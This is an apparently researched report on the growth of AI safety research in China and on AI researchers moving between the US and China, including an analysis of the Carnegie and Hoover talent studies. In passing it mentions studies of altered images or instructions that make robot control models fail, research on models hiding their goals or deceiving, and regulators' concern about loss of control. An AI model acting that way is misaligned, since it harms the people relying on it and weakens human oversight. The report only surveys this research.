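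The case that the association affected university research is weaker. Concordia was already counting nearly 15 papers a month about a year before the association launched, and there is no sign that the association gives research grants. Its main contribution is probably access to foreign experts. On July 18, 2026, for example, it held a closed-door discussion in Shanghai about testing advanced AI and protecting critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

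### Demand from regulators and companies

For about six months in 2023, the Chinese government kept companies from launching chatbots to the public while it wrote standards for them. Companies with finished models they couldn't release had a strong reason to learn how to control what those models said. Some methods for making a chatbot avoid banned political topics can also make it refuse to help someone make a poison, so companies' demand for these methods could have supported alignment research even where officials mainly wanted censorship. The delay coincides with the start of Concordia's count, but no published study has tested whether it contributed to alignment research.

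Official interest in other risks has grown since then. A national standards committee now has a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, with vice-chairs from CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for work on anticipating the risks of advanced AI (*AI Safety in China #26*). The committee has also published a long study of the safety of AI agents (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). CAICT invites companies to sign up for safety tests (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, 2026). Writing each new standard or test requires experts, many of whom work at universities.

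A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. By September 2026, however, Concordia was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and AI's biological risks.

Beijing's local government set up the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment, which studies how to oversee advanced models and, eventually, systems more capable than people. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads it, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners (Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*). Researchers who never left China can join a laboratory like this, though they are not eligible for the Overseas Young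 Scientists Fund.

Companies are also interested, but their priorities are narrower. On November 18, 2026, Alibaba and Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan agreed to set up a joint center for research on *anquan*. Its first nine projects cover attacks on large models and defenses against them, the security of agents and devices, software security, and data privacy (TMTPost's *华中科技大学与阿里巴巴联合成立AI前沿安全研究中心*). This agenda would suit Xingjun Ma, who studies attacks, better than a theorist studying whether a model is hiding its goals.

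Public commitments have been weaker than these partnerships. Concordia's 2026 report found that five of ten major Chinese companies had recently published a safety evaluation with a model, though not necessarily with every release. The Chinese companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish plans for managing severe risks had not done so by July 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's host guesses that these companies see setting standards as the government's job. If so, researchers who want to influence safety practice in China may get further by working with regulators than by persuading individual companies.

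### The AI safety hub at Tsinghua

In mid-July 2026, a couple of days before the World AI Conference, Tsinghua University's College of AI opened the *Qingzhi* AI Safety Hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽), which it hopes will attract researchers from abroad. The university announced the launch, along with an international symposium, in a news item dated July 21. Most of what is known about the hub in English comes from the host of The Cognitive Revolution, who attended the opening and later found no English-language coverage of it.

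Speakers repeatedly named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) as models. Both give researchers from different organizations a shared place to work. The founders said they had counted about 16 such hubs worldwide and want theirs to join the leading ones. Their hub plans to host foreign researchers temporarily and pay for its own students to visit hubs abroad.

One of the hub's five founding board members is a European professor who, according to the host, is taking a post at Tsinghua to help develop and lead the hub. The host attended under rules that forbid naming participants, so the professor's identity and the terms of the job are not public. A foreign scientist who moves to Beijing is not a returnee, but could influence students there in much the same way.

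Organizers said the money came from neither the government nor the university. The host inferred that it was philanthropic, which would be unusual. American safety research developed largely in nonprofits, where one wealthy donor could support an unpopular idea for years. Chinese nonprofits have less freedom to support such ideas, so most safety research in China takes place in universities. That gives hiring committees and grant reviewers more influence over the field than they have in the United States. A privately funded hub could support people whose ideas do not fit an existing department, if its donors tolerate unusual work.

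The College of AI, whose dean is Yao, already had contacts with the safety community abroad. In March 2026, four months before the hub opened, the head of the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the International Dialogues, led a delegation to the college for a safety seminar. The dialogues and the hub share people and aims, but this does not show that the dialogues led to the hub.

Presenters at the opening credited Western groups for earlier work or inspiration, showing the logos of Apollo, Palisade, the American evaluator METR and the UK AI Security Institute on their slides. The hub's exchange program was only just beginning, so the presenters had learned about this research in other ways.

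The exchanges will make future counts of returnees harder to interpret. For example, a Tsinghua student who publishes from Berkeley during a short stay at Constellation would count as a returnee under the looser publication rule that Cao and colleagues used.

### Where Chinese and Western agendas differ

Chinese safety researchers give more attention to robots, judging by The Cognitive Revolution's selection of papers. In November 2025 a Chinese team published *When Alignment Fails*, which shows how altered images or instructions can make a robot's control model fail. Six months later, the team proposed a defense, STRONG-VLA, which trains the model to withstand such interference before teaching it the task. The model keeps much of its resistance after the task training. Chinese companies and officials expect AI agents to operate machines soon, so this is a practical problem for them.

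These researchers also tend to have conventional academic careers. The host asked a professor with many safety papers whether colleagues talked over lunch about how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that. The professor's colleagues did not read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario about a race to superintelligence, because its treatment of US-China rivalry made it "too political". A Chinese researcher can thus study deception by models without sharing the outlook that drew many Americans to the subject.

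The largest difference the host reported was over the aim of alignment. One approach gives a model clear rules and trains it to follow them reliably and accept correction. The other tries to give it a good character, so that it acts well in situations that rules don't cover. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude is a prominent example. The host found that Chinese researchers firmly favored the first approach. When the host asked several of them whether anyone was designing an AI constitution based on Confucian thought, none could point to such a project. One professor said that they were all engineers and that their generation knew less traditional philosophy than any before it.

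This is one visitor's impression from two weeks of conversations, partly through interpreters, and Anthropic sponsored the episode. Chinese research is more varied than the account suggests. By 2024 Fudan researchers had proposed an evolutionary method for aligning agents with social norms, and a Tianjin University group had examined whether developers could control a model's values across languages. Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University has since modeled negotiations between cultures over shared values. These projects address whose values a model should have as well as whether it obeys, though none of them amounts to a Confucian constitution.

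It is unclear whether returnees brought Western priorities home. If they did, the groups they lead should show more interest in character than groups led by researchers trained in China, but nobody has compared the two.

### How to separate the influence of people from that of papers

Concordia's database is a good starting point because it lists each paper's senior authors. A study could record when each of them first published on safety and when, if ever, they moved to China. Lyu published on safety before moving, and so brought that expertise to China. Someone who returned in 2018 and published nothing on safety until 2024 more likely learned about it from papers or from colleagues in China.

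Coauthor records could show whether returnees taught others. If a Tsinghua professor's first safety paper was coauthored with a returnee, and the professor later publishes on the subject without them, the returnee probably helped. If researchers in many cities began studying evaluation awareness within months of an important Western paper, and had no coauthors in common, the paper is a better explanation than returnees.

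Citations are harder to use because almost everyone cites the same famous papers. Citations of a returnee's lesser-known work would be more useful. If colleagues in the same department cite that work far more often than similar researchers elsewhere do, they probably learned about it in person.

Comparing departments could provide an estimate of how much hiring returnees increases safety research. Suppose that departments that hire a returnee with alignment experience go from two safety papers a year to six, and similar departments without such a hire go from two to five. The hire would account for only one of the four additional papers, and influences that reached both groups would account for the other three. This estimate could be too high, because a department already moving toward safety research is more likely to hire such a person. It could also be too low if the returnee helps students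 at other universities, as Tianxing He's monthly lunches may do.

The main thing missing is a dated list of researchers' moves, which someone would have to compile from CVs and employers' announcements.

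## AI researchers' moves between the United States and China, 2025 and 2026

Several groups have traced where AI researchers studied and where they work now. They found that China employs a growing share of the field, largely because it produces and keeps more of these researchers. Both governments changed the terms for moving between the two countries in 2025 and 2026, mostly too late to affect the figures available so far.

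### New measures in the United States

| Date | Measure | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | State Department announces that it will revoke visas of some Chinese students | Chinese students in the United States |
| May 2025 | White House proposes cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half | Academic researchers of every nationality |
| July 2025 | House Republicans try to revive the China Initiative through a spending bill | Scientists with ties to China |
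| September 2025 | President Trump imposes a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions | Employers hiring skilled workers from abroad |
| September 2026 | The administration has proposed an H-1B fee of $103,265 | Employers seeking new H-1B visas |

The student measure covered people with Communist Party connections and those in "critical fields", which could include AI. Three months later, Trump said the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, so students choosing a doctoral program that fall had received contradictory signals.

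Proclamation 10043, the 2020 order against graduate students with ties to China's military-civil fusion strategy, stayed in place throughout 2025 and 2026. In November 2026, Damien Ma of Carnegie China was still urging Washington to rescind it, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

The H-1B is the main US work visa for skilled foreigners. Trump's proclamation of September 19, 2025, imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for workers abroad, and immigration officials later confirmed that it did not apply to students who changed status within the US. A California company could therefore hire a Chinese student graduating from Stanford without paying, but would owe $100,000 for a graduate it hired directly from Beijing. The payment did more to keep new people out than to push existing residents home. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*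 (Stan, 2026) mentions a proposed fee of $103,265, which would extend the policy.

The budget proposal would have cut the National Science Foundation's funding from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected most of the cut in January 2026, but universities had already spent months deciding how many students and postdocs to take without knowing the outcome. A Chinese postdoc whose supervisor loses a grant may go home as a result, even though this kind of pressure has nothing to do with suspicion of China.

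Faculty members organized a public letter against the attempt to revive the China Initiative. The prospect of new prosecutions could affect a researcher with an old Chinese contract even if the Justice Department never opened a case. The CHIPS Act's ban on malign foreign talent recruitment programs still made it risky to combine a federal grant with a Chinese post.

### New measures in China

China's K visa took effect on October 1, 2025. The State Council created it for young foreign scientists and engineers, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. Most returnees do not need it because they are Chinese citizens. It could help returnees who have become American citizens, as well as foreigners with no earlier link to China.

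*In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article by Zeyi Yang, describes two years in which China offered international researchers "lucrative research grants" and easier entry. The extra round of the Overseas Young Scientists Fund in 2025 was more useful to young scientists returning to China.

Other Chinese policies worked against recruitment. News reports in 2026 described restrictions on foreign travel by AI staff. A researcher who has a partner abroad, or who expects to meet collaborators at foreign conferences several times a year, might turn down a good offer for fear of being unable to leave. It is unclear how far the restrictions extend beyond companies to university professors, and a safety researcher who tests a company's unreleased models could be more likely to face them than one who works on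 theory.

CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at the RSIS school of international studies in Singapore, who expects the effects to differ by seniority. Famous researchers and founders may still have the contacts and money to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. Li worries about losing "the tacit layer", the know-how that people pass on by working together and that papers leave out. A returning alignment researcher could bring this know-how to a Chinese department.

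### How Carnegie defines a top researcher

The most-quoted figures on AI migration come from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* by Ma and Binyi Yang, which the Carnegie Endowment published on September 23, 2026. It continues a series that the think tank MacroPolo began with the 2019 NeurIPS conference.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top researchers working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Top researchers working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
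| Top researchers with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share working in China | 57% | 69% |

The decimals in the first two rows come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

A "top" researcher here is anyone named as an author on a paper that NeurIPS accepted. In 2025, 25,677 people were named on 5,823 accepted papers, and Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these people. This definition is less selective than the study's comparison to Navy SEALs suggests. The conference accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, when it accepted 1,428, and every author counts equally, regardless of contribution. Many authors are students. Under MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, for example, coders recorded the highest degree an author had earned or was still pursuing.

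A researcher counts as "Chinese-origin" if their undergraduate degree came from a Chinese university, regardless of nationality. Someone from Chengdu who went to college in Michigan therefore counts as American-origin, even after taking a job in Shanghai.

The career histories come from OpenReview, a paper submission website where people fill in their own profiles. Earlier editions used small random samples, while the new one covers the 40 percent of authors whose full careers Ma and Yang could trace. The larger sample reduces random error, but it can't correct for differences between authors with complete profiles and the rest. If doctoral students in Beijing fill in their profiles more carefully than engineers at American companies do, China's share will look too high.

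The starting point is also in some doubt. Sheehan and Zhuang, writing for the same organization nine months earlier, gave the 2022 shares as 42 percent for US institutions and 28 percent for Chinese ones. By those figures, the American share fell by about 8 points, not 12, and China's gain is nearly the same.

### How much of the change comes from people who never left

In 2022, about 26 percent of all top researchers had earned their first degree in China and worked there (0.46 × 0.57, from the last two rows of the table). By 2025, the share was about 39 percent (0.57 × 0.69). These researchers account for nearly all of China's gain.

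About half of that gain came from the larger share of authors who had started in China, rather than from decisions to stay or return. If the share of Chinese graduates working in China had remained at 57 percent, China would still have reached about 32 percent of the total. The other half came from the rise in that share to 69 percent.

That 69 percent includes both researchers who stayed in China throughout and those who went abroad and came back. A separate analysis of the same conference by The Economist makes it possible to estimate roughly how many were in each group. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that The Economist found nearly 70 percent of the researchers with Chinese first degrees remained in China in 2025, and around three-fifths had continued their studies there.

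If all of those three-fifths also took jobs in China, people who had studied abroad and returned would make up at most 9 of the 69 points, or about an eighth of the Chinese graduates working in China. But some people leave after a Chinese doctorate. *China AI Atlas*, by Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective, finds that 79 percent of the China-trained PhDs in its sample are now in China. If the same rate applies to the three-fifths, returnees could make up at most about 22 points, or just under a third. Anyone who went straight from a Chinese bachelor's degree into a Chinese job would lower both estimates. The sources use different samples, so the range is only a guide, but it suggests that most of these researchers had never gone abroad to study.

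None of those people needed to be recruited from overseas, so their presence in China is not the result of a talent program for returnees. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that more of them could have taken doctorates abroad if US visas had been easier to get. If so, US restrictions helped China by reducing the number of students who left.

### What the ratio of 30 to 1 counts

The Times article summarizes one of the study's results by saying that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) more explicitly describes that one as a researcher who moved from the United States to China. A reader could easily conclude that 30 Chinese researchers leave for the United States for each one who returns.

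For every 30 people with a Chinese first degree who work in the United States, one person with an American first degree works in China. This ratio excludes returnees, such as someone with a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon who now works in China. If 1,000 researchers with Chinese first degrees moved from the United States back to Beijing, the ratio would fall only because fewer of them would be working in the United States.

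The ratio depends on a very small number of researchers in China with American first degrees. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites an earlier finding that 38 percent of top AI researchers at US organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, and Carnegie reports a rise of 4 points since then. That makes 42 percent, or close to 1,500 of the roughly 3,500 sampled researchers in the United States. The ratio therefore implies only about 50 people in China with American first degrees, some of whom are probably Chinese citizens who went to college in America and came home. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, and with numbers this small, a few dozen people could account for much of the change.

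Still, the Times is right about foreign recruitment. In the sample, 40.6 percent of researchers work in China. If 39 to 40 percent of the sample both earned their first degree in China and work there, only about one in 40 top researchers in China earned that degree elsewhere. The K visa had been available for less than a year when Carnegie published, so it is too early to judge whether it helps.

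The study also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures match the number of people in the sample working in each country minus the number who took their first degree there. They therefore add up moves over whole careers, some made decades ago, rather than measuring migration during 2025.

The United States depends more on Chinese-origin AI researchers than it did in 2022, but it attracts a smaller share of them. They make up about 42 percent of the American AI research workforce, up from about 38 percent. On the same figures, the proportion of all Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States fell from about 38 percent to about 25 percent.

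### Why few established researchers have gone back

Sheehan and Zhuang followed a fixed group of 100 Chinese-origin researchers already at American institutions and found 10 departures over six years. Because the group was fixed, this finding is compatible with a large shift toward China. Carnegie's figures compare two different sets of authors, and most of the 2025 set were not at the conference in 2019.

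Sheehan and Zhuang also classified institutions by headquarters location. A researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would count as working for a US institution, so the 87 who stayed with American employers may not all have been in the United States. Because the study covered only 100 people, the true rate of departure to China could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 17 percent.

The *China AI Atlas*, which groups 10,969 researchers by the year they finished their doctorates, suggests that those who return usually do so seven to ten years after graduating. On that schedule, most people returning in 2026 graduated between 2016 and 2019, and the full effect of the 2025 visa measures on new graduates might not be visible until the 2030s. The national grant is meant to bring people back much sooner, after three years of work abroad.

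Growth in the field alone would probably increase the number of AI researchers returning to China. The sample has 164 researchers who graduated in 2015 and 1,480 who graduated in 2025. If 5 percent of each class returned in a given year, that would be 8 people from the first and 74 from the second, with no change in anyone's willingness to return. The real growth in class size was probably smaller, because the sample includes only people who published at three leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and many of the 2015 graduates had stopped publishing by then.

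### DeepSeek's authors

Another source of data is the author lists on papers from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of 223 DeepSeek authors in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution and Stanford covers 356 authors from seven papers.

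Career histories were available for 271 of the 356 authors on a leading Chinese AI team. Of these, 145, or 53.5 percent, had never held a recorded position outside China. If the other 85 had all spent their careers in China, the share would be 65 percent, and if none had, it would be 41 percent. In either case, a large part of the team developed without foreign training.

People with foreign experience were still important to the company. Only ten of the 31 authors who appear on all seven papers belong to the wholly Chinese group. The 80 authors with any US affiliation were the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each, though a few highly cited people can raise such an average.

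Zegart and Johnston also report that 70.3 percent of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and they say American institutions train researchers who then leave. This figure can't serve as a return rate because everyone in the sample had worked on a paper for a company in Hangzhou. A researcher who went from Peking University to Google and stayed there would almost never be included. Sheehan and Zhuang's 10 percent comes from a sample chosen before anyone knew who would leave, so it is a much better estimate for established researchers.

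### Companies and universities compete for the same people

Of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China, five became professors, two founded companies and two took leading roles at large technology firms. Yang Zhilin, the better known of the two founders, earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then started Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, over 1,700 times the 4 million yuan startup package in the earlier example.

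That comparison is a poor guide to salaries, but it explains why companies can offer things universities can't. A researcher at a well-funded company can help train a frontier model and can also own part of the business, which has no equivalent in a university salary. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies have been giving employees shares to keep them.

State funding draws researchers toward universities instead, because winners of the Overseas Young Scientists Fund usually work at one and choose their own topics. A researcher who wants to spend five years studying whether people can supervise systems more capable than themselves may find no company willing to fund it. An engineer who wants to make a chatbot more resistant to attacks could do much the same work at a company, with higher pay and better models. University groups are therefore likely to lose more of their applied safety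 researchers than their theorists.

After a professor has arrived, companies can still hire away the group's doctoral students and postdocs, and losing one experienced member would hurt a new group of five.

Universities took the top two places in Carnegie's 2025 ranking of employers, with Peking University first and Tsinghua second. Google had led in 2022. The ranking is based on papers at an academic conference, so it counts doctoral students who publish there but misses returnees who join companies to work on unpublished models. The data therefore probably undercount moves to companies, the ones that should worry universities most.

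Newspapers' lists of returnees, by contrast, are biased toward famous academics, because universities announce famous hires and companies often don't. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel laureate and the creator of the first plant-identification app. VnExpress's *5 prominent Chinese scholars return home after decades at top US institutions* includes Chen Min, a mathematician who left Purdue University for the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports more than a dozen prominent departures in part of 2026, including that of Chen Ye, who joined Zhejiang University after nearly two decades in the semiconductor industry.

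These cases help show what kinds of people move and where they go, but not how common such moves are. Editors choose the names for their prominence, and nobody lists the professors who turned down offers from Chinese institutions. A dozen departures would also be few compared with the 1,409 returning scientists that SCCEI reports for 2022 alone.

### Push, pull and the order of events

According to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma attributes the shift toward China to both push and pull factors, and points to the strength of China's AI industry, which includes DeepSeek and Moonshot. Sheehan and Zhuang say that researchers who wanted to work at the forefront of AI had few places to do so in China five or ten years ago, but can now do it there in their first language.

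Returnees and recruiters give several reasons for returning to China. *china draws ai researchers back from silicon valley*, a summary of a Financial Times article, mentions safety, infrastructure, children's schooling, pay that can be higher after taxes and living costs, and doubts about getting a long-term work visa or a green card. RIETI's *China in Transition* adds attractions such as social status and a sense of taking part in national development.

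Returnees' accounts of why they moved are good evidence that a reason played a part, but poor evidence of how much it mattered. A researcher who returned because of an aging parent, an expiring visa and a professorship could truthfully cite any of the three. People who have just taken a job in Beijing also have reason to emphasize what attracted them to China over what went wrong in the United States. Stories about returnees also leave out people who considered the same offer and stayed, who could help show which reasons were decisive.

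The 2025 visa measures can't have caused much of the change since 2022, a caution that IANS also reports. Authors submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers in mid-May, before the student visa announcement and four months before the H-1B payment, and most had chosen where to study years earlier. Chinese scientists in other fields had been returning in growing numbers since the 2000s.

Earlier US measures fit the dates better. Proclamation 10043 had been in force for five years by then, long enough to redirect students who would otherwise have been finishing American doctorates. But China's AI industry also grew rapidly during those five years. Either would lead more graduates to stay in China, so the rise from 57 to 69 percent isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

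Carnegie found that the share of Indian talent working in the United States also fell, though Indian researchers faced no China Initiative and no equivalent of Proclamation 10043. South Korea kept 77 percent of its own graduates, a higher share than China did, without any comparable conflict with Washington. Good jobs at home, general US visa problems or growing opportunities elsewhere can evidently produce similar patterns. Scrutiny of China is therefore less necessary to explain the Chinese figure, although it could still have added to it.

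A better test would compare Chinese students covered by the proclamation with similar students who were not. There is no public list of the affected universities, so a researcher would have to reconstruct one from visa refusals. Another test could compare people already working in America on federal grants, who face disclosure rules, with those at companies, who mostly don't. No published study makes either comparison for AI.

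### No count of AI safety researchers

None of these sources counts AI safety researchers separately. Carnegie Endowment describes its authors as working on model capabilities, efficiency, adaptation and compression, among other subjects, and does not mention safety. Zegart and Johnston's sample comes from one company. Sheehan and Zhuang record whether people work in industry or academia but do not classify them by research topic.

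Even a good breakdown would include very few safety researchers. If 3 percent of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers worked on safety, that would be three people, and at the overall departure rate the expected number of returnees would be 0.3. The same percentage of Carnegie's sample would be about 310 people, including around 45 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States. If a tenth of those 45 returned to China over six years, the country would gain four or five safety researchers.

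A count could start from the safety papers at each year's NeurIPS and their authors' OpenReview profiles.
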